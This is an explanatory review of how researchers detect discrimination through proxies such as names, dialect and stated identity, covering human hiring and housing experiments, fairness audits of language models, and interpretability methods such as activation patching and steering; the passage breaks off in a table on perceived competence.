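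Names can signal more than race. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. An employer who prefers Barbara to Tanisha may therefore be responding partly to age. Researchers cannot fix this just by looking up when people with each name were born, because the ages people infer from names poorly match the true ages.

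Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates*, show that applicants perceived as warmer and more competent get more callbacks in North American hiring experiments. As with beliefs about class, this is a problem only if the names suggest these traits directly.

Butler and Homola (2017), in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, address the question more directly by combining detailed public records with an experiment that used many different names. Because names associated with the same race differ in other traits, using many names lets researchers see whether responses follow race or one of those traits, which an experiment with only two names cannot do.

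Researchers can now look up what many names convey. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. Charles Crabtree and colleagues have published ratings of perceived race, income, education and citizenship for 600 names. An experimenter can use these lists to choose Black and white names with similar ratings for education and income, then check that the difference in perceived race is still large.

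### Pooling hundreds of experiments

Correspondence experiments have found discrimination in hiring on almost every continent except Africa, according to IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies*. Worldwide, applicants from ethnic minorities receive about a third fewer positive responses than similar applicants from the majority. Recent meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments to investigate when and where the gaps are larger.

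Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 American experiments covering 243,202 applications and found no overall gap between men and women. As with the Fortune 500 companies, differences in opposite directions offset each other in the average. The share of women in an occupation predicted which gender employers preferred. In occupations dominated by women, white women got more callbacks than white men, but Black women had no such advantage over Black men. Signalling gender with only white names would therefore produce a result that does not apply to everyone.

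Lippens (2025), in *The cyclicality of hiring discrimination*, examined 283 studies from around the world, covering about 1.4 million applications, to find out whether discrimination rises and falls with the economy. In theory, prejudice costs employers more when workers are scarce because rejected applicants are harder to replace. Discrimination increased with unemployment for ethnic minorities in Western Europe and for older workers, but Lippens found no consistent pattern for racial minorities or women in North America. He predicts that ethnic discrimination in Western European hiring would almost disappear if jobseekers and vacancies were in balance, which is a bold extrapolation because researchers cannot randomize the state of the economy.

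Employers and landlords also seem to respond differently to the same kinds of signal. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) compared 2,928 results from hiring and rental experiments. They estimate that racial and ethnic discrimination is about 15% greater in hiring than in renting, or about 7% greater after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Discrimination by social origin, meaning class and wealth, is much greater in renting, perhaps because landlords worry about unpaid rent. If so, a name that suggests poverty as well as race is a worse proxy for race in experiments on landlords than in experiments on employers.

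A meta-analysis reduces chance error but cannot correct for a weak proxy. Devos and colleagues take account of the country, the year and the minority group in each experiment, among other things, but not of how clearly the names signalled that group. If studies of landlords used names that signalled race less clearly than those in studies of employers, racial discrimination would appear lower in renting than in hiring even if landlords were just as prejudiced as employers.

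### Groups that vary by different amounts

Even a name that conveys only race can produce a gap that is hard to interpret. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that a correspondence experiment can find a gap in either direction when employers have no prejudice and think both groups are equally able on average. This can happen just because one group varies more than the other in ways a résumé doesn't show.

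Suppose employers want people who would score at least 60 on a test of ability, and are more likely to call an applicant the more likely they think such a score is. Applicants with a weaker résumé have an average ability of 50 and those with a stronger résumé have an average of 70, whichever group they belong to. But the standard deviation around these averages is 10 in group A and 20 in group B. If ability follows a normal curve, these are the chances that an applicant would score at least 60:

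| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker résumé (average 50) | 16% | 31% |
| Stronger résumé (average 70) | 84% | 69% |

Researchers who sent out only the weaker résumés would find that employers favour group B, because a weak applicant needs to be unusual to reach 60 and group B has more unusual people. With the stronger résumés, they would find that employers favour group A. If employers were also prejudiced against group B, researchers using only the weaker résumés could miss that prejudice completely.

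How serious this problem is depends on what we mean by discrimination. An employer who prefers group A because its members are more predictable still treats individuals differently because of their group. Rose would call that discrimination, and Kline and colleagues note that the Civil Rights Act forbids it whatever the employer's motive. The experiment shows that the name changed the decision, but it does not show that employers are prejudiced or expect less of one group on average. The result also may not hold for applicants with better or worse résumés.

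The economist David Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) proposes a correction that requires an experiment in which applicants also differ in some qualification that affects hiring. In the example, the stronger résumé adds 20 points of ability in both groups. That is two standard deviations in group A but one in group B, so callbacks respond more to the résumé in group A. Researchers can work out from the size of this difference that ability varies twice as much in group B.

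They can then put the groups on the same scale. With the weaker résumé, the average member of group A is one standard deviation below 60, and the average member of group B is half a standard deviation below 60. Since group B's standard deviation is twice as large, both averages are the same distance from 60, and the apparent preference for group B disappears.

The correction assumes that employers value the extra qualification equally in both groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results show how this assumption could fail. Better résumés did much less for applicants with Black names, which under the correction would imply that employers think Black applicants vary more. But employers who stopped reading at the name would produce the same pattern, and then the corrected figure would be wrong. Few experiments have the necessary data. Researchers who wanted to apply the method to discrimination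 against minorities in hiring and housing identified only ten suitable studies.

### Hiding the signal instead of changing it

Hiding a signal from decision-makers can also show how it affects their decisions. The best-known example is a study of American orchestras by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000). Many orchestras had begun to hold auditions behind a screen, so that the jury could hear the musicians but not see them. Some laid carpet to muffle the sound of women's shoes. If juries had been biased against women, the screen should have helped women relative to men.

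Simply comparing women's success rates before and after the change could give the wrong answer, because the screen may affect who applies. Suppose ten experienced women audition without a screen and five advance. Once there is a screen, 20 less experienced women also audition. Six of the experienced women and three of the others advance. The screen has helped the experienced women, but the success rate for all women has dropped from 50% to 30%.

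Goldin and Rouse therefore compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen. They estimated that the screen made a woman 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds. However, only a limited number of musicians had auditioned both ways, so the estimates are imprecise. In semi-final rounds, the screen appeared to hurt women. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged the large margins of error and the contrary result but thought the evidence as a whole suggested that the screen helped women. Critics such as the statistician Andrew Gelman have since argued that the data are too noisy to justify citing the 50% figure as confidently as people often do.

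A screen hides a musician's age, race, looks and identity as well as her gender, so its effect may not be due to gender alone. If juries used to favour players they knew, and most of those were men, the screen would help women even if the jurors had no view about gender itself. A name on a résumé can have a similar problem, but an experimenter can try a different name, while a screen always hides all these traits together.

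Darkness hides less, and the police do not choose when it falls. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway's comparison of traffic stops in daylight and darkness, mentioned earlier, uses only the evening hours that are light in summer and dark in winter, to avoid comparing people who drive at noon with those who drive at midnight.

Suppose that between six and seven in the evening, 50 of every 100 drivers the police stop in daylight are Black, compared with 45 of every 100 they stop in the dark. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are 50/50 = 1 in daylight and 45/55 = 0.82 in the dark, so they are 1.22 times as high when the police can see who is driving. This calculation is useful because it doesn't require knowing what share of the drivers on the road are Black, which is usually the hardest figure to find. Grogger and Ridgeway applied the method to Oakland, California, and found little evidence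 of racial profiling.

The method assumes that, at a given hour, any change in who drives and how they drive between the light and dark parts of the year is the same for every race. It tends to underestimate profiling, because street lamps let officers see some drivers at night. Officers can also profile at any hour by stopping a type of car that they associate with Black drivers or by concentrating on Black neighbourhoods. The daylight and night-time figures would then be the same, and the method would miss the profiling.

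## What have changes of names, dialect and stated identity found about AI models?

Researchers can submit the same application to a language model under every name on a list and record each answer, because the model normally handles every request separately. They therefore observe both potential outcomes, R(white name) and R(Black name), for the same applicant. They can't do this with an employer, who would not react afresh to the same application under a second name.

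Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models using the design of the Fortune 500 experiment. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and gave it pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs (5.8%). It called back only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, so the gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. An experiment on employers could estimate this gap but not the share of pairs in which the answer changed with the name.

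Models can answer identical requests differently, so a different answer after a name change does not prove that the name caused it. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining variation by repeating identical requests. A small open model at temperature zero gave the same score 97% of the time. Three commercial models, whose temperature the researchers could not set, did so only 35% to 56% of the time.

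Researchers therefore need to know how much the answers vary when the request stays the same, and it is easy to make the wrong comparison. Morla and colleagues scored each applicant under six kinds of name and subtracted the lowest score from the highest. In an early draft, they found that this range was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same request, and took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the range of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two, even when the scores vary only by chance. If scores follow a normal curve, it is expected to be 2.25 times as large, so chance explained nearly all of the result.

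A corrected analysis of more data found a consistent order among the six groups in four of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group.

Names can signal social class as well as race, and repeating the experiment does not separate the two. When Morla and colleagues checked how the names in their study were perceived, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social class varied with it. They describe a name as a surface proxy and do not claim to have intervened on race in a causal graph.

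### Four cues for the same group

If a model responds to race itself, different proxies for race should give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer did not depend on the user's race or gender, and signalled the user's identity in four ways:

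- **First name:** a note before the question gave a name, such as Tyrone.
- **Dialect:** another model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. This cue signalled only race.
- **Earlier conversations:** the prompt began with real exchanges between a chatbot and a member of the group.
- **Stated identity:** a note said, for example, that the user was a Black man.

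They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. For each question, they calculated how far a cue moved the model's answer from its answer without a cue. They then checked whether different cues moved the answers to the same questions in the same way.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different data sets | 0.92 |
| Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
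| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, different cues | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The last two rows matter most because they show that answers depended more on how the prompt signalled a group than on which group it signalled. Adding a Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as adding a white name, so most of the change probably came from adding any name at all rather than from race.

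Even the moderate correlations may exaggerate how well the cues agree about race. Names and stated identities both came in a short note before the question, and the note itself may have affected the answers. Every shift was also measured against the same set of answers without a cue, so chance variation in those answers would make unrelated cues look somewhat alike.

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues showed bias in opposite directions, by more than chance could easily explain. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

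The majority is not necessarily right, and many of the differences were small. Names and earlier conversations usually gave ratios close to 1, so a slight change could reverse their direction. The results still cast serious doubt on any claim that a model is biased for or against Black users if the claim is based on only one kind of signal.

### Checking whether the model recognizes the signal

Cues may give different results because some have a weaker first stage than others. When testing a model, researchers can measure the first stage by questioning the model itself instead of surveying other people. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown, using the same prompts as the main experiment. The table shows how often the models classified users as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists.

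| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | About 0% |
| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | Under 2% | About 0% |

To get the first stage, we would subtract how often the model gives the same answer for the white version of the cue. If GPT-5.2 never gave that answer for white names, the first stage would be about 0.09 with one list of names and 0.36 with another. A model that responded only to the race it inferred should then show a racial gap about four times as large with the second list.

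OLMo2 never classified users as Black on the basis of dialect, but dialect changed its answers more than it changed either other model's. If the first stage really is zero, meaning dialect has no effect on the race OLMo2 perceives, then perceived race cannot explain the change and the exclusion restriction must fail. The wording itself is a likely explanation. Rewriting a question in dialect lowered its reading level, while adding earlier conversations raised it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task.

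A model's inference about a user's race predicted its answers in seven of the nine. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between users it classified as Black and those it classified as white. When users were grouped by the race the cue was meant to signal, the difference was only $238 and not statistically significant. But nobody randomized the model's inferences, so whatever led it to classify a user as Black may also have affected the recommendation directly.

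A recognition check also relies on a model's answer to a separate question. A low figure could mean that the signal had no effect, or only that training discourages the model from guessing a user's race. To avoid relying on such answers, researchers can try to find the attribute in the model's internal activations.

### Dialect

In the best-known study of dialect, published in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues compared the attitudes models express about African Americans when race is explicit with the associations they make with speakers of African American English. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that the explicit attitudes were positive and the associations with dialect highly negative. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, appeared to widen the difference.

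The comparison of four cues, on which Hofmann was a senior researcher, tested dialect again on newer models. The results for dialect agreed least with those for the other cues, which supports the earlier conclusion that a model's response to a stated race may not predict its response to an indirect signal. But the effects did not consistently favour white users. OLMo2's ratio of outcomes for Black and white users was above 1 in two kinds of advice (1.04 and 1.08) and below 1 in the third (0.92). This experiment neither replicates nor refutes the negative associations found earlier, because it tested advice given to users rather than judgments about speakers.

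Dialect is also hard to interpret as a proxy. Changing the dialect of a question changes its grammar and vocabulary, and with them its formality, whereas a name can be put before a question without altering it. Tonneau and colleagues had no matching white dialect, so they compared African American English with standard English. Many Black Americans do not speak African American English, and some of its speakers are not Black.

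Yet a model can disadvantage Black users through dialect even if it never infers their race. Suppose it recommends asking for a salary $2,000 lower whenever a user writes in African American English. Most of the people who lose money will be Black, whatever the reason for the recommendation. This is proxy discrimination as Kilbertus and colleagues define it. The failure of exclusion, meaning that dialect affects the recommendation other than through perceived race, matters only if we want to call the $2,000 difference an effect of perceived race.

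### Names and stated identities in hiring

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by 2.1 points, about the same as the gap Kline and colleagues found among large employers. The other thirteen models in the audit by Gao and colleagues date from 2024 or later, and none clearly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, with strong statistical evidence. The evidence was weaker for two more that favoured Black names, and the remaining four showed no clear difference.

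The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. A model's release date can't explain all the differences. Meta released two Llama models within a few months of each other in 2024, and the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.0 points while the larger showed almost no gap.

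In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models which of two candidates with different qualifications to hire, for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. Twenty of the models had gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. The other nine had been trained only on ordinary text.

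Among the aligned models, being a woman raised the odds of selection by 13% and being Black raised them by 8%, while having a disability lowered them by 6%. A model choosing between two equally qualified candidates would therefore pick the woman over the man about 53 times in 100, the Black candidate over the white one 52 times, and the disabled candidate over the non-disabled one 48 times. The table compares the models with human employers in earlier correspondence experiments. Its figure for race is 9% instead of 8% because it averages separate estimates for each model.

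| Group | Aligned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more | 4% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 9% more | 32% fewer |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 6% fewer | 41% fewer |

The two columns differ sharply for race, but they measure different things. Employers decided whether to respond to an application and usually had to infer race from a name, while the models were given each candidate's race and had to choose between two candidates. Stating race ensures a strong first stage, but a standard block of demographic information also makes the purpose of the test easier to guess.

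Wang and colleagues also compared ten aligned models with versions from before alignment training. Training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, making both about five times as large. The disability penalty grew by 152%. The alignment data for one family of models contained fewer examples advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities, which might explain the difference.

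These percentages partly reflect the models' choices becoming much less random after alignment, which would have made any existing preference easier to see. Qualifications had almost no influence on the choices before alignment, and training increased the weight of every qualification by between 235% and 352%. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than the weight of qualifications, while the disability penalty grew less.

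### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

Lukk lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Results differ even among studies of GPT-3.5 alone. In one of the mixed audits, Huy Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that models preferred women's names when choosing from a group of job candidates but recommended lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time.

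Lukk suspected that the test format was responsible and varied it using 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. Fourteen models rated requests individually, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them. The models gave ethnic minorities higher ratings when rating requests individually, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests.

The models also showed a larger racial gap in funding when the purpose of the test was less obvious. In transparent tests, they received copies of the same request with different names and usually split the money equally. In disguised tests, the requests told different stories, and Lukk rotated the names among them so that race did not depend on the story. The gap was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. Both gaps were small compared with the effect of the reason someone needed help, such as whether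 they lost a job because of drinking or because the company's sales were weak.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and fixed their main test in advance. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. For each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's, making 36 planned contrasts. None remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

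The reversal did not appear either. Models rated job applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage that Lukk found. When they ranked applications in disguised tests, they showed no detectable penalty for Black names. But Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, while earlier tests required a strict order, so some of the original reversal may come from forcing models to choose between nearly equal cases.

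An applicant's place in the list had the largest estimated effect in the study. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on ranking was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates were too imprecise to establish which effect was larger. Still, an auditor who always listed white names first could mistake the effect of list position for racial bias.

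Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake themselves. When they reworded the instructions, models appeared to score applications with Black names 0.32 points lower. But their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones paired with white names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points. Researchers who control every name can still confound names with qualifications if they don't combine the two evenly.

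Format therefore explains less of the disagreement than Lukk's results suggested, at least in these three fields. Differences between models are a better-supported explanation, since Gao and colleagues used the same résumés throughout and still found gaps in both directions. The choice of proxy also matters, because a stated race is easy to recognize and may trigger behaviour that a model learned in alignment training, while dialect can affect the answer through wording alone.

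### Pain management

American doctors tend to give racial and ethnic minorities less treatment for pain than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) examined whether models reproduce this pattern when a case states the patient's race and sex or gives only a name. They wrote six cases and took 50 more from a set written by a clinician. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering.

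The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid. Young and Matthews compared each group with white men on the same cases. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Six differences remained significant under a less demanding correction within a single configuration. All six occurred when the case stated the patient's race, and they favoured Black patients: the models rated their pain about 0.15 points higher or offered them opioids about 10 percentage points more often.

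These results are much stronger evidence about pain ratings than about opioids. For the 50 clinician-written cases, the researchers could rule out differences in ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. Most differences in opioid decisions were within 10 percentage points, but from the six original cases alone, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20. The models differed far more from one another, recommending the high opioid dose for white men in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

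The study also shows how relying on one name can give a misleading result. Gemma 3, a model from Google, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Young and Matthews used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Patients in the other groups averaged 0.133 points more than Greg Baker but only 0.010 more than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only reference name, the model would have seemed to underrate white men's pain. Young and Matthews did not formally test this difference, but it is a good reason to use several names for each group.

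### What a null result shows

A test that finds no significant difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to their triage rankings. They estimated an added disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. With extra data, they could rule out a hiring penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black names. In lending and triage, they could not rule out penalties as large as those in Lukk's study.

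Even the bound for hiring applies to names, not to perceived race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether the models associated each name with the race it was meant to signal. They took the names from a list that researchers had tested on people, but models may not interpret the names in the same way. If the first stage were 0.20, a penalty of 0.052 positions for a name would correspond to 0.26 positions for a full shift in perceived race, assuming exclusion holds.

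A null result is more informative when the model clearly recognizes the signal. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames associated with the upper class. When asked to guess the social status associated with each name, seven of the models put significantly more weight on high status for elite surnames than for common ones. The largest difference was 62 points out of 100, for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

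The same surnames had little effect on how the models evaluated otherwise identical applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships or legal aid. For five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, any difference was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were less precise. A model can therefore associate a name with a social group without using that association in a decision. But four of the models answered "unknown" for everyone's status when that answer was allowed, so a recognition check that allows it could have missed what they could infer.

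Some tests cannot detect bias even if it exists. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models copied it every time, so their ratings would have been equal across groups however they would have assessed the symptoms. Similarly, Vohra and Ravikiran found that models always gave equal ranks to applications that were identical except for names associated with different races. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties between names need not reflect an effort to hide a racial preference.

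When the models had to choose a test's purpose from a list, all of them identified those transparent tests as tests of fairness. They chose the same purpose for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of disguised tests with no demographic differences. When they described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of their answers about the disguised tests mentioned fairness or bias. Disguise therefore seems to work, though the multiple-choice answers alone would have suggested otherwise.

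A model can also treat groups equally because it is bad at the task. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight AI systems on résumés and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. If a model gives nearly everyone the same score, changing an applicant's name or qualifications has little effect.

An average difference of zero between groups can hide differences for individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Average length and tone barely changed between groups, and the factual content stayed mostly stable, but the sentence assessing how well an applicant suited the job sometimes changed noticeably with the name. These changes did not consistently favour any group, so an audit that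 compared group averages could miss them. If an applicant received a weaker assessment under her own name than under another, and the change was larger than the model's ordinary variation, she was still treated differently because of her name.

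## Can an AI model's internal representation of the attribute be changed directly?

An experimenter can change the race an employer perceives only by changing a signal, such as a name. If a developer has released a language model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, researchers can instead pause the model while it processes an application, change the computed values that seem to represent the applicant's race, and let it finish. A perfect edit would change perceived race, the treatment that Greiner and Rubin study, without changing the application's text.

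A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, has 18 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. The last token's final activation determines the next word, such as "Yes" or "No". The numbers aren't labeled, so researchers must first work out which combinations of them carry information about race.

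### Proxy use in programs

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues looked inside simpler programs for the same reason. By their definition, a program has "proxy use" of an attribute if some step in its calculation is strongly associated with the attribute and influences the output. They first stated this definition in a companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017).

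An example from Datta and colleagues, with numbers added, shows why it matters to examine a program's internal steps as well as its decisions. Half of a bank's applicants live in white zip codes and half in Black ones, and half of each group are keen to borrow. The bank approves keen applicants from white zip codes and reluctant applicants from Black ones, so it approves 50% of each group, and comparing approval rates reveals no disparity. But one step in the bank's program checks whether the zip code is white. To measure that step's influence, Datta and colleagues replace its result with the result for a random applicant and count how often the decision changes. The replacement differs from the original result half the time and always reverses the decision when it does, so the influence is 0.5.

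The association between a proxy and the protected attribute must run in both directions. Suppose a bank lends only in two zip codes, one white and one Black. It uses applicants' zip codes, which reveal race, but its test of whether an applicant lives in one of the two is unrelated to race, so the test doesn't count as a proxy.

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable conditions. One condition is that a program does not use race if its inputs are statistically independent of race. Another is that replacing race with a perfect stand-in still counts as using it. Their own definition therefore depends on how the program is written, so one program can count as using race while another that always makes the same decisions does not. Unlike the test of Kilbertus and colleagues, this definition needs no causal graph, but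 someone must still judge whether each use is acceptable.

Changing the representation directly works for decision trees and linear models, whose code divides into readable steps. In a language model, information about race may be spread over hundreds of numbers that are not named in the code, so researchers have to find that information before they can test its influence.

### Three ways to change an activation

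Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers run the model on a source text, such as "The patient is male", and save the activation at a chosen layer and token. They then run the model on a second text, the target, replace an activation in that run with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Steering adds a direction instead. Researchers average the activations for many applications with Black names, subtract the average for matching applications with white names, and add a multiple of the difference to a new application's activation h:

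h′ = h + α(average for Black names − average for white names)

The strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α reverses it.

Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace, meaning a set of directions, whose exchange has the same effect as exchanging names. For a source applicant s and a target applicant t, the exchange is

h′ = P⊥h(t) + Ph(s),

where P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Researchers first record what the model decides when the target's application has the source's name. A search procedure then adjusts the subspace, but not the model, until the exchange reproduces those decisions as often as possible.

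Suppose an activation had just two numbers, the first for perceived race and the second for qualifications. The target applicant has (−1, 5), the source applicant has (2, 3), and the average difference between the groups is (3, 0).

| Method | Target's new activation |
|---|---|
| Patching the whole activation | (2, 3) |
| Steering with strength 1 | (2, 5) |
| Steering with strength 10 | (29, 5) |
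| Exchanging only the race subspace | (2, 5) |

Patching the whole activation also replaces the qualifications, while strong steering gives a value for race far beyond that of either applicant.

### Race in admissions and hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied distributed alignment search to Gemma 2B and to LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The models decided whether to admit invented applicants to 20 universities or hire them for 40 jobs. Only the applicants' names indicated race.

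In Gemma, exchanging a 500-dimensional subspace at the last token gave the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of admissions test cases and 84% of hiring test cases. The researchers balanced the test cases, so guessing would have matched about half the time. The best result for LLaMA was 72%.

They then gave every applicant the average value within the subspace. To measure bias, they calculated the standard deviation of the decisions for Asian, Black, Latino and white names (with yes as 1 and no as 0) for each set of qualifications, then averaged these standard deviations and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the four decisions always agree and 50 if two groups always get a yes and two get a no. Giving every applicant the same value reduced Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring.

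Averaging made the gap in acceptance rates smaller and reversed its direction. Before averaging, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names. Afterwards, it admitted 57.5% and 63%, respectively.

If the subspace were Gemma's general representation of race, intervening on it should also reduce bias on other prompts. Using the subspace learned from admissions cut the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. But when the prompt presented the same admissions information as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace made Gemma reject almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the intervention lowered the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but replacing the entire activation with an average lowered it to 5.05, so little of the reduction can be attributed to the subspace specifically. The results for LLaMA carried over even less.

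### Gender and race in medical text

Gender seems easier to locate inside a model than race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 7B, an open model, to describe invented patients with various diseases. It made 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients female, compared with about 76% of real American patients.

The researchers took the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and patched it into the last part of the disease's name. Patching worked best at layer 18. At its natural size the patch did not change the patients' gender, but doubling it made every patient male, with little effect on the quality of the text. A patch taken from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked too. It also worked in sentences about nurses and secretaries, changing "she" to "he" or otherwise making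 the subject male in 25 of 26 cases.

For race, both early and middle layers mattered, and patching a single layer had less effect. Patching several neighbouring layers together had a larger effect, which suggests that information about race is more spread out.

Ahsan and colleagues next used patching to look for bias. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed the references to gender, and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The table compares patching in an attribute with stating it in the prompt.

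| Difference in patients judged at risk | Patched in | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black patients minus white patients | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The figures agree closely for gender. They differ for race, but the patching estimate is too imprecise to show that patching reveals more bias than an ordinary prompt. The researchers also measured something like a first stage by having the model name the patient's gender or race after the patch. It named the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78%.

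### Equal decisions and unequal steering

Patching and steering can also change decisions in models that pass a test in which only the applicant's name changes. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% with Black names, and it decided the two applications differently in only 22 pairs.

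Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from a length near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then almost vanished in the final layer. Tripathy and Buckmann steered 32 approved applications with white names towards the Black average. Steering in layers 18 to 24 at a strength of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black names towards the white average changed few decisions.

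They conclude that the model contains a hidden biased association that can still affect its decisions. However, the direction of the bias differs between models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a Chinese model that also approved both groups at similar rates, steering worked best on applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not reliably reverse decisions, because the model became unlikely to give either permitted answer.

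As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model with differences between two sets of white names or two sets of Black names, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were also much smaller, so the same strength setting changed the model's internal representation less. A stricter placebo test would have scaled all the differences to the same size.

### Perceived competence

Researchers can also steer something the model may infer from the attribute. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by averaging activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences by novices. They tested it on 111 résumés for an IT job.

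| Model | Hired after steering towards novice | Hired without steering | Hired after steering towards expert |
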